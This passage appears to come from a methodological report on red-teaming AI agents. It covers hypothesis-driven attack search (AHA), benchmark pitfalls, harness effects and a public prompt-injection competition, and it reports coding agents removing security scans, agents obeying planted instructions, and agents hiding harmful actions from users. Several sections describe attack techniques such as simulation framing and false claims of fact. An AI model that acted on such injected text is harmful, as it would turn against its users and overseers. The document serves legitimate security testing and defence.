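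This agent commits to a mechanism, a predicted failure and a falsifier. Another agent then writes the attack. It can't change the hypothesis, even if it thinks the hypothesis is weak, because a weak hypothesis should get the chance to fail. AHA runs the attack in a sandbox with an empty working folder and a ten-minute limit, and records the target's messages and tool calls. A further agent compares the record with the hypothesis and gives one of three verdicts:

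- **Confirmed:** the predicted failure happened through the predicted mechanism.
- **Falsified:** the falsifier occurred.
- **Inconclusive:** neither happened, for example because the target crashed, ran over budget or got sidetracked by asking a question.

Before the coding agent removed a security scan through a series of small edits, AHA had predicted that the agent would judge each edit separately and overlook their combined effect. AHA had also listed five observations that would count against this prediction. For example, the agent might refuse at the step that removed the scan, or it might make the scan optional only with someone's approval, which would have suggested that it had noticed the danger. None of the five occurred and the agent removed the scan, so AHA recorded the prediction as confirmed.

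Every ten rounds, a reviewing agent looks for attacks that repeat old ones with a few words changed, types of harm that have been neglected, and hypotheses that are too vague to be disproved.

### When AHA accepts a hypothesis

AHA keeps a running score for each hypothesis:

confidence = (confirmations + 1) ÷ (observations + 2)

Only confirmations and falsifications count as observations, so inconclusive rounds don't affect the score. AHA accepts a hypothesis for later use once it has at least three confirmations, a confidence of at least 0.6, and at least one confirmed round in which the attack caused the harm.

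Three confirmations and no falsifications give a hypothesis a value of 0.80. One falsification lowers this to 0.67, which still passes, but a second lowers it to 0.57, which does not. A fourth confirmation then raises it to 0.63, which passes again.

The requirement for actual harm excludes hypotheses that correctly predict the target's behaviour without exposing a weakness. AHA also ignores a success if the falsifier occurred in the same round, because the AI judge on one benchmark sometimes marked a run as harmful when the target had refused.

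The score isn't the probability that the explanation is true. AHA more often retests hypotheses that have recently worked, so its tests aren't a random sample. The formula also leaves out how likely each attack was to expose the weakness, which a team can account for when it updates a probability after a run of failures.

### How the hypotheses did on new cases

AHA attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each tested with the models MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It used three benchmarks. In AgentHazard, a user leads the agent towards harm over several messages. In AgentDyn, the attacker plants instructions in the results of the agent's tools. DTap includes both kinds of attack and runs them on working copies of business systems, such as customer and patient records.

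There were 18 combinations, with up to 100 rounds in each. AHA accepted 117 hypotheses, which had 574 confirmations and 85 falsifications between them, and recorded another 269 ideas as failures. It then froze the accepted hypotheses and wrote one attack, with no retries, for each held-out case, meaning a case it hadn't seen during the search.

On average, 47.0% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the strongest of five automated search methods. During its search, AHA made 594 attempts against Claude Code and 634 against Codex, while the other methods each made at least 826 and 917, respectively. These counts exclude the work of writing and reviewing hypotheses, so AHA didn't necessarily use fewer resources overall.

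AHA had an advantage in the comparison because its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most rival methods searched with the weaker Qwen-3.7-Max. The developers therefore repeated the test against DeepSeek-V4-Pro with AHA's agents also running on Qwen, leaving out one rival that had already used the stronger models.

| Benchmark | AHA with Qwen | Best rival with Qwen | Difference in cases |
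|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 of 90 |
| AgentDyn | 33.9% | 23.2% | 6 of 56 |
| DTap | 53.1% | 52.0% | 1 of 98 |

AHA tied on one benchmark and led on two, though it led on DTap by only a single case. But the best rival method differed between benchmarks. AHA averaged 52% across all three, while the most consistent rival averaged 44%. AHA's advantage therefore seems real but smaller than the main result suggests, and the evidence for it comes from only one target model.

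On DTap, the attacks published with the benchmark did slightly better than AHA's. Each published attack was written for a specific test case, whereas AHA had to apply a general explanation to a case it had never seen. A team that already has a good attack for a particular case may gain little from developing a general explanation.

AHA's results also depend on which models it targets. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, newer Kimi and DeepSeek models resisted far fewer injections than recent Gemini models did. AHA would probably succeed less often against the best-defended models, and its lead over other methods might also change.

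### What the falsifier contributed

The developers also removed parts of AHA one at a time. The table shows success on held-out cases, averaged over both coding agents and all three models.

| Version | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AHA | 76.1% | 22.6% | 42.2% |
| No falsifier | 55.4% | 15.2% | 30.3% |
| No repeated confirmation | 73.7% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| No review every ten rounds | 63.9% | 21.1% | 38.4% |

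Removing the falsifier lowered the success rate in all 18 combinations, by 13.36 percentage points on average, which left AHA almost level with the strongest competing method in the main comparison. Accepting a hypothesis after its first success, instead of waiting for three confirmations, lowered the success rate by only about 4 points.

According to the paper's appendix, the version without a falsifier accepted any attack the judge marked successful, without checking whether the predicted mechanism caused the success. The 13-point drop therefore measures the value of that check. It doesn't show how much AHA gained from writing the falsifier in advance, because no version wrote the falsifier after seeing the result and then applied the same check.

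Still, the result gives a red team a reason to read the record of a successful attack. Suppose the email assistant sends out a document after reading a message that claims to come from a manager. If it does the same when the message claims no authority, the claim wasn't the cause. A team that assumed it was would design its next attacks to impersonate managers and might recommend a fix that wouldn't work.

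### When a failed attack wasn't a fair test

The team can learn little from a failed attack unless the attack reached the model and the target was able to carry it out. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a prompt injection benchmark with 43 attack cases. The software inserted the attacker's text only if the description of where to put it matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 cases the description didn't match, so the agent never received the attack, but the benchmark still counted the run.

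The scoring had the opposite fault. It recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by what the agent did with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The benchmark had reported a 62.8% attack success rate against one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In corrected tests, the model read the injected text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it. It may still be vulnerable to attacks adapted to it, because these tests used only fixed attacks.

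Shaw's replacement software checks each case before the test begins. It rejects a case if the place for the attacker's text doesn't exist, if the user's task would never lead the agent there, or if the attacker's goal requires a tool the agent doesn't have. It also rejects a case if the agent couldn't complete the user's task even without an attack.

An agent that can't do the ordinary task can also look secure. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested agents that look up papers and follow their references. Llama-3 got far enough to encounter the trap in only eight runs, 1.8% of its total, and fell into it in seven. An average over all its runs would have made it look almost immune. The study classes such agents as untested.

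AHA had similar problems. In one AgentDyn round, it planted a false notice in a tool's result, but the notice named the wrong object and never appeared. The attack worked only because AHA had planted a backup in a later result. On DTap, the coding agents tended to use their built-in tools or ask the user a question instead of touching the business systems that the judge inspected. These runs looked like refusals. The developers removed the built-in tools, which made the test valid but made the targets less like the products people use.

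### Wrong hypothesis or bad attack?

Once the team knows the test was fair, it can look for where the attack stopped. *MUZZLE* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for web-browsing agents, separates agents that ignore the attacker's goal from agents that adopt it but don't finish. If the malicious instruction was in the agent's input but had no effect, MUZZLE treats the wording as the cause and writes a stronger or different version.

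Suppose the red team sends the email assistant 20 messages telling it to forward a company document, and all 20 fail. The logs might show the following:

| What happened | Attempts | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removed the instruction before the model saw it | 6 | The filter catches this wording, but the team learns nothing about the model |
| The model read the instruction and only summarised the message | 11 | These wordings are weak, or the mechanism is wrong |
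| The model tried to send the document and the harness held the message for approval | 3 | The model does obey, but the enabling condition is false for attachments |

The success rate is zero, but the model complied in 3 of the 14 attempts that reached it, so the original hypothesis was wrong only about the harness. The team had earlier seen the assistant send a plain message to an outside account without asking anyone. It can now hypothesize that the assistant will copy the document's text into the body of a message and that the harness will allow it. The team should also correct its diagram and revise every other hypothesis that assumed attachments could be sent without approval.

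The 11 ignored messages are harder to interpret. Rewording the same demand may not help if the model resists demands in general. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested whether a different kind of argument works when the attacker's goal stays the same. In one of their 90 cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, and the buyer wants $1,074.99. In the evidence, the buyer can demand the larger sum, invent a policy that requires it, predict trouble if the agent pays less, claim the system can't process a smaller amount, reinterpret the figure in the record, or misstate what the record authorises.

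Each case included up to three independently written versions of each type of argument, which reduces the chance that one lucky phrase explains a difference in success between types. The researchers also ran every task without an attack to confirm that the agent could do it. Across five models, false rules, false limits on what the agent could do and false statements of fact all worked more often than direct demands. When a defence looked for injected text and removed it, demands succeeded only 2.4% of the time but false statements of fact succeeded 12.1% of the time, so a team that tried only demands would have overestimated the defence.

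Before dropping a hypothesis about the model, the team should try several kinds of argument, each in more than one wording. If the hypothesis names one kind, such as false authority, the team can drop the hypothesis when that kind keeps failing and still keep the attack path on its list.

AHA does not reliably distinguish a false hypothesis from a badly executed attack. Many of its falsifiers include a refusal by the target, and a clumsy attack can cause a refusal even if the mechanism is real. AHA also marks its 269 failed ideas as not worth exploring again. It ran 1,228 rounds, and the accepted hypotheses account for 659 of the recorded verdicts, so most of the failed ideas probably had only one or two tests. Some of them may be correct hypotheses that AHA rejected because the attacks were badly worded.

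Attack ideas tended to fail when the attacker only asserted something, such as having permission, and to work when they gave the agent a problem it had to resolve before it could finish its task, such as a blocked step. A red team can use this pattern to rewrite a failed attack before giving up on the hypothesis.

### Repairing the enabling condition

A repair can also test an explanation. If an attack works because the harness doesn't check permission, adding the check should stop it. AHA's developers wrote one repair for each family of mechanisms and replayed the AgentHazard attacks from the same starting point. The repaired harness required the owner's authorisation before a privileged action, to stop attacks that relied on claims of authority. It also compared the accumulated changes with what the task allowed, to catch harm split across several steps.

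The repairs lowered the success rate by 36.0 points on average across seven families. The developers then combined the repairs and compared the combination with three general defences.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Prompt Guard, a small filter for jailbreaks | 68% |
| A safety warning in the system prompt | 62% |
| Llama Guard, a language model that screens messages | 49% |
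| Repairs to the enabling conditions | 35% |

The repairs did best on average, though Llama Guard was slightly better in two of the six combinations of model and coding agent. This is good evidence that many of the enabling conditions were real. But the developers replayed attacks written for the unrepaired system, and an attacker who knew about the repairs could write new ones. The owner also has to specify in the harness which actions and resources to allow for each task, which may be difficult if the system is a general assistant. The team should check that the new limits don't block legitimate work.

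The repair for fictional framing applied the ordinary permission rules even when the user presented the task as a story or simulation, but 58% of these attacks still worked on DeepSeek and 78% on Kimi. The figures are rough because there were only 28 such attacks. Either the repair left a gap or AHA had misidentified the condition that made the attacks possible. A red team should reopen a hypothesis after a result like this, even if several earlier tests had confirmed it.

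### Reusing hypotheses on a different target

AHA's developers also used hypotheses from one target to write new attacks on another. The table compares these transferred hypotheses with those AHA found on the second target.

| Change | Borrowed hypotheses | The target's own hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| To another model, on AgentHazard | 68% | 77% |
| From Claude Code to Codex | 38% | 44% |
| From Codex to Claude Code | 41% | 50% |
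| From DTap to AgentHazard | 54% | 77% |
| From DTap to AgentDyn | 7.7% | 25% |

When hypotheses from one model were used with another, they kept 88% of the success rate on average, but results varied widely between pairs of models. Hypotheses from DeepSeek worked in 87% of cases with MiniMax, compared with 76% for MiniMax's own. Hypotheses from MiniMax worked in only 43% of cases with Kimi, compared with 71% for Kimi's own.

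Changing the coding agent lowered the attack success rate by 6 to 9 points. Changing the benchmark usually lowered it more, and the lowest rate was 7.7%, when AHA applied hypotheses from DTap to AgentDyn. AHA's developers attribute the poor transfer to hypotheses that depended on business systems that keep their state between steps. Success also depended on how the attacker reached the agent. Hypotheses from AgentHazard, where the attacker is the user, succeeded in 50% of DTap's direct cases and 28% of its indirect ones.

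A team testing a new product can start with hypotheses from similar products, provided it first checks that each hypothesis's enabling conditions hold for the new product. For example, the hypothesis that an assistant will send email without approval doesn't apply to an assistant that can't send email.

Old attack texts can keep working too. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed unchanged emails from a prompt injection competition on models that weren't used in it. The emails succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. On other benchmarks, GPT-5's rate was at most 0.2%. These models are now old, but the gap is a reason to keep attacks that have worked against a product and not rely on public tests alone.

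### What to retest after an update

Newer models generally resist jailbreaks better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success mostly fell with each newer model in a family. But a team can't assume that every update is an improvement. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the success rate across the two types of attack used on all three models fell from 5.8% on Opus 4.8 to 2.7% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% on Fable 5.1. For requests about crime and economic harm, the success rate of a single persuasive rewording rose from 0.5% on Fable 5 to 15.7% on Fable 5.1, though part of the increase may be due to a change in the attacking model.

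Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave coding agents projects whose setup instructions pointed to an untrusted source of software. When the source was on the user's own computer, one model caught the attack in all 10 runs through one harness but in only 9 of 30 through another. When the source was on an outside website, the same model caught the attack in none of 10 runs through the first harness and all 10 through the second. A team that tested only one version of the attack would have picked the harness that did worse on the other version.

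Bagmar and Saraf counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything, since a warning afterwards comes too late. They also tested the agents on harmless projects, and the agents raised no false alarms. Without that control, an agent that objected to every project would have scored perfectly.

Other studies also found large effects from the harness:

- In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an attack that adapts to the target's replies succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the same model ran inside a scientific agent.
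- *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that a change of harness could multiply a model's attack success rate more than fourfold and change which model was safest.
- In *ClawSafety* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to malicious add-ons than to email in one harness (55% and 45%), but more vulnerable to email in another (62.5% and 50%).

The *ClawSafety* result means that an update to the harness can change the order in which a team should test its hypotheses. For the email assistant, the team might plan its retests like this:

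| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The model | Every hypothesis about what the model obeys, including those that failed before |
| The harness | Every enabling condition, then a sample of attacks through each entry point |
| The system prompt | Hypotheses that depend on a written rule, and ordinary tasks that the new wording might disrupt |
| A new tool or data source | Paths that the team ruled out because the assistant couldn't reach something |
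| A new filter | Old attacks, reworded attacks and entry points that the filter doesn't cover |

The team should check the enabling conditions first because this is usually quick, sometimes requiring only another search of the code for paths. It can then run the old attack and a new one written from the same hypothesis. If the old attack fails and the new one works, the weakness is still there but the old attack's wording no longer works. If both fail and the harness now blocks the action, the owner has probably fixed the weakness. If both fail and the harness hasn't changed, the model may have improved, but the team should try other kinds of argument before closing the hypothesis.

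Some test results will change between runs by chance. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, repeated 3,652 measurements and got a different answer 13.0% of the time. At that rate, a team that ran 50 test cases once before and once after an update would see six or seven results change even if the update had no effect.

Repeating each test helps, but small samples can still mislead. In the experiments by Bagmar and Saraf, all ten runs usually agreed, but where they didn't, the uncertainty was large. An agent that catches an attack in 6 of 10 runs might have a true detection rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. Suppose an attack on the email assistant worked in 9 of 20 attempts before an update and works in 3 of 20 afterwards. If the update had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time, so the team should run more attempts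 before telling the owner that the update helped.

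## What predictions miss and what broad search adds

A red team that tests only its own predictions can miss weaknesses it didn't suspect. The team's description of the system may omit the faulty part, or nobody may yet know why that kind of failure happens. Broad search, in which people or programs try many attacks without a specific hypothesis, can find some of these weaknesses, but it can miss others.

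### Looking only where trouble is expected

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much a red team's instructions affect its results. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, and the most specific named instructions for making the poison ricin. They had a language model write 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, refined the attacks automatically and ran them on five open models.

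The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical difference between targets changed them by a factor of 1.31. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often when the instructions were more specific. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and 5.3% with the most specific. This may be partly because broad instructions let the attacker choose easier goals. For psychological harm, attacks with the most specific instructions succeeded most often.

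This is indirect evidence about human teams, because a model did the attacking. The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded, not which harms the attacker missed. Still, Feffer and colleagues are right that an exercise can't rule out harms that no one was told to look for.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives an example from cryptography, where academics long judged systems by their mathematics. A 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. Researchers from other backgrounds later found further kinds of attack that searching harder for mathematical flaws hadn't revealed, such as working out a secret key from the time a calculation takes.

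Gaikwad sees the same problem in AI safety tests written in English. He sent Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests in English and in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 in the 375 translated attempts (9.3%). The exact rate is uncertain because software translated the requests and a small model judged the replies. Because the requests came from an existing English list, the experiment shows that the list misses failures in other languages, but it doesn't test Gaikwad's larger claim that such lists omit whole kinds of harm.

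A team could have predicted this gap, since mismatched generalization makes less common languages an obvious place to check. A team can reduce its bias by working from a theory or a diagram instead of its members' memories of past attacks. But someone still has to think of the language, and Gaikwad argues that people who live and work in different settings from the developers are more likely to think of it.

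### Parts missing from the description

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. The programs that supply these tools, called MCP servers, describe them in ordinary language, and a red team may copy those descriptions into its threat model. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers and found 3,449 cases where the description gave the wrong meaning for a tool's input and another 3,093 where it didn't explain what the tool returned. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that some mismatches between description and code reveal unsafe behaviour, and notes that outdated or incomplete documentation can cause mismatches without bad intent.

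Suppose the email assistant's calendar tool is described as only reading events, but its code can also send invitations with attachments. The team's diagram is then missing a way for documents to leave.

A team with the code can find that route by scanning it, and a team without the code can test each tool directly. Neither method helps much with a component the team doesn't know exists, but an attack with an open-ended goal might expose it. For example, if the injected text asks the assistant to get a document to an outsider by any available means, the assistant may use a route that isn't on the diagram.

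### Failures with no known mechanism

No diagram or theory would have led anyone to predict the spelling mistakes that one of the attacks on the Comet browser depended on.

To prevent harmful actions, the team often doesn't need to predict an attack's wording. For example, closing the path that the Comet testers had predicted would stop the attack however the attacker worded it.

Blocking actions in the harness helps much less when the harm is in the text itself. If a model gives dangerous advice or a false summary, the harness may have no action to block. A filter might catch the output, but it has to judge language, as the model does. Broad search over many wordings is therefore most valuable for finding jailbreaks and misleading answers.

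### Failures among people and organisations

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teams concentrate on models and miss failures that arise when models, users and organisations interact. It proposes examining a system at seven stages, from the decision to build it to its retirement. At the first stage, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI. During maintenance, it checks whether staff have stopped responding to alerts because too many were false.

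Describing more of the system answers part of this criticism. Earlier, the team treated the hypothesis about incoming mail as false if the harness held every outside message for the user's approval. A description that included the users might record that they approve 50 messages a day and rarely open the attachments. The team could then predict that users will approve a stolen document labelled as a routine invoice, and test this with staff who have agreed to take part. Frequent rejections would count against the hypothesis. The team can also describe the company, including who learns that the vendor has changed the model and who can switch the assistant off.

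A two-week exercise can't reproduce some other failures, such as those that may develop as people come to rely on the assistant over many months or as several agents affect one another. For these, the paper recommends monitoring after release and a regular exchange of findings between those who study the organisation and those who test the model. Attacks also can't settle whether the company should use the assistant at all, because that is partly a question of values.

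*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also acknowledges that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI and that tools for mapping these interactions still need to be developed. The paper reports no experiment, so it can't show how many more failures a team would find with the wider description.

### Dreadnode's automated search

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent that runs broad searches. Their company, Dreadnode, has given it more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. A strategy is a procedure for writing and improving attacks. Crescendo, for example, moves a conversation gradually from harmless requests to harmful ones. A transform changes the form of a request, perhaps by translating or encoding it, and a scorer judges the reply. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the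 agent chooses the methods, writes and runs the code, and sorts the results by severity.

Dheekonda and colleagues tried the agent on Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model that Meta released in April 2025. They gave the agent 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 tries, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

The reported success rate of 85% is misleading. It matches the 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but 152 of those findings were of low severity. The attacks produced 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals, so at least 152 findings must have come from attacks that the target model refused. The 59.5% figure also depends on a single model, Kimi, which both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

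The study also used only three strategies and four transforms from Dreadnode's much larger stock. By the company's own measure, 80% of attacks succeeded with no transform, so Llama Scout was too easy a target to show whether a large stock helps. All the goals concerned what the model would write, so the study didn't test for flaws such as a missing permission check or an unsafe tool. In the GreyZone tests on working applications, Dreadnode's service succeeded far less often, though it was allowed far fewer attempts.

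Dheekonda described further limits in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert testers. He said skilled people still do better at finding new combinations of flaws, at deception that depends heavily on context, and at testing kinds of system that few people have attacked before. A team will probably also struggle to predict such weaknesses, so a large catalogue of known attacks doesn't cover what the team's predictions miss.

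The agent sometimes refuses to build an attack because its underlying model misclassifies the test as a real attempt to cause harm. A team should record these refusals, or it may think it has tested a subject that the agent skipped. A full assessment takes days, and someone must work out which of several hundred findings matter. Dheekonda also said he hadn't coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing, or checked whether the weaknesses remained in later versions of the tested model.

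Automation has an advantage when the goal is already clear. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an analysis of 214,271 attempts on 30 security challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Gaikwad accepts results like this but points out that each challenge had a fixed goal. Such results show that software searches a known list well, but not that it can notice when the list is incomplete.

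### What 464 attackers found

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants planted text in content that an agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and then give the user a reply that didn't reveal it. The competition used 41 scenarios and 13 models, and the organisers hid the models' names.

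Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attackers beat Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. These are all older models, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the rates don't describe current products.

For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so one idea could produce many successes. In the largest group of near-copies, 63 attacks told the agent it was inside a simulation and supplied fake controls for the simulation. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

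One participant wrote all 63. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the search was narrower than the number of entrants suggests. The template would also have been easy to rank too low because AHA had rarely found weaknesses based on fictional framing, though it tested different models and kinds of attack.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team borrowing old attacks should therefore start with ones that beat a well-defended model, because it learns little when attacks taken from weak models fail. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten, so one failed repeat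 doesn't mean a weakness has gone.

The competition searched broadly only over the wording of attacks. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attacks, but the organisers had already chosen where the attacker's text would appear and which action counted as harmful, so participants couldn't discover an unsuspected entry point or a new kind of harm. The result is good evidence for searching widely along an attack path that a team has already predicted, but it doesn't show whether the team has predicted the right paths.

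Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a public bug bounty on agent harnesses used in real products. The bounty pays people for finding flaws, and it should test more than the model alone.

### The state of automated methods

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe the usual setup for automated red teaming, in which one model writes attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges the replies. They say testers often prefer older models as attackers because newer ones refuse to write harmful prompts. That choice may make the attacks weaker, since more capable attackers did better in the experiments by Panfilov and Kurakin and their colleagues. A capable model that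 is willing to attack would be better than an old one.

The judge is a weak point. The review cites research in which changes to the style of replies and deliberate manipulation raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. In the worst case, the judge passed every harmful answer as safe. A broad search may produce far too many replies for people to read, so such errors can hide the weaknesses it was meant to find. Srivastava and colleagues recommend using several judges and having people check a sample.

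Fixed attacks can also make a defence look much better than it is. According to the review, attackers who adapted to a range of defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the same defences had reported that fixed attacks almost never succeeded. The original research, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), included a competition in which people attacked ten models and five defences. Red teams running a broad search should therefore change their attacks in response to failures instead of running through a catalogue once.

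Srivastava and colleagues advise teams to automate most testing and save human experts for complex or new attacks. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) similarly divides the work into tasks for software, for people with AI assistance, and for people alone. The review covered only open-access papers in English and left out the main preprint server, so it is an incomplete guide to a field where much work appears first as preprints.

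### Dividing the budget

None of these sources tests how much of a budget should go to unguided search. AHA's modest lead over automated search methods is a reason to give predictions a large share, but it was measured on coding agents and doesn't imply a particular ratio.

Suppose the team testing the email assistant sets aside 50 of its 250 attempts for unguided search. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, all 50 would fail about 78% of the time, and the team would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At the competition's average rate of 3.2%, all 50 would fail about 20% of the time.

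Making fifty attempts by hand is therefore a poor way to look for rare wordings. Software can easily make the many attempts needed, while people explore unusual features and combinations of tools. It makes more sense to divide testers' time than to count attempts. For example, the team could run an automated search overnight at the start, so that there is time to investigate what it finds, and leave two of its ten working days for free exploration.

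The people exploring freely shouldn't see the list of hypotheses. In AHA, the agent looking for new hypotheses likewise couldn't see the existing ones. The instructions can name a broad aim, such as making the assistant act against its user's interests. In the experiments by Feffer and colleagues, broad instructions had the highest overall success rate, but by a small margin (18.3%, against 16.1% at the middle level of detail). Instructions with examples of harmful behaviour did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%). But only certain sets of instructions included examples, so other features of those sets may explain the gap. Testers may also copy the examples, which would defeat the purpose of free exploration.

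### Turning surprises into hypotheses

A team that finds a successful attack by accident has only the attack's text until it learns why the attack worked. According to *Agent Hacks Agents*, most automated search methods keep the attacks or strategies that worked but not the conditions that made them work.

Suppose a tester sends a calendar invitation that describes a simulation, and the assistant forwards a company document. The team can then change one thing at a time, sending the same text by email and sending another invitation that makes the request without mentioning a simulation. If both invitations work repeatedly and the email doesn't, mentioning a simulation probably wasn't the cause.

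The team might then hypothesise that the harness filters email but not invitations. A log showing that the filter had checked the invitation would count against this. The original success doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because the team based the hypothesis on it, so the team needs new attacks to test it. The team should also add the calendar to its diagram and ask why it was missing, since other sources of outside text may be missing too.

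The team should keep a record of what it covered as it works:

| Part of the email assistant | Hypotheses tested | Unguided attempts | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | 4 | 20 | Messages in languages other than English |
| File search | 2 | 5 | Files shared by other companies |
| Calendar invitations | 1, added after a surprise | 25 | Changes to existing events |
| Saved notes | 0 | 0 | Everything |
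| Users' approval of outgoing mail | 0 | 0 | Whether users read what they approve |

Without this record, the owner might assume that the team tested the saved notes and found nothing wrong. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing or at least describing the testers' instructions as well, because readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were looking for.

Gaikwad suggests separate measures for how efficiently a team searches for known harms and how quickly it finds new kinds. A red team could count how many of its confirmed hypotheses began as surprises. If most of its serious findings started that way, its description of the target is poor, and it should spend more of the next exercise on unguided search.

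### When every prediction fails

Suppose the team gives each of 12 hypotheses a 30% chance of being true, tests them, and all 12 appear to be false. If the estimates were sound and the hypotheses independent, this would happen only about 1.4% of the time. The team should therefore suspect a mistake before telling the owner that the system lacks these weaknesses.

The attacks may never have reached the model, as happened in most cases of the benchmark that Shaw audited. The hypotheses may also have shared a false assumption, such as a wrong guess about the model family. To check the test itself, the team can try a simple injected instruction on a copy of the assistant with its protections removed. If the instruction fails even there, the test is probably at fault.

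If the tests were sound, the 12 weaknesses are less likely to exist, but the team has learned almost nothing about any it didn't list. The student teams using STRIDE typically missed most of the known threats, apparently without noticing. If the email assistant has a flaw in its saved notes, a dozen failed attacks through incoming mail won't reveal it.

In its report, the team should also separate paths that the harness blocks from attacks that the model merely ignored, and list the saved notes as untested.
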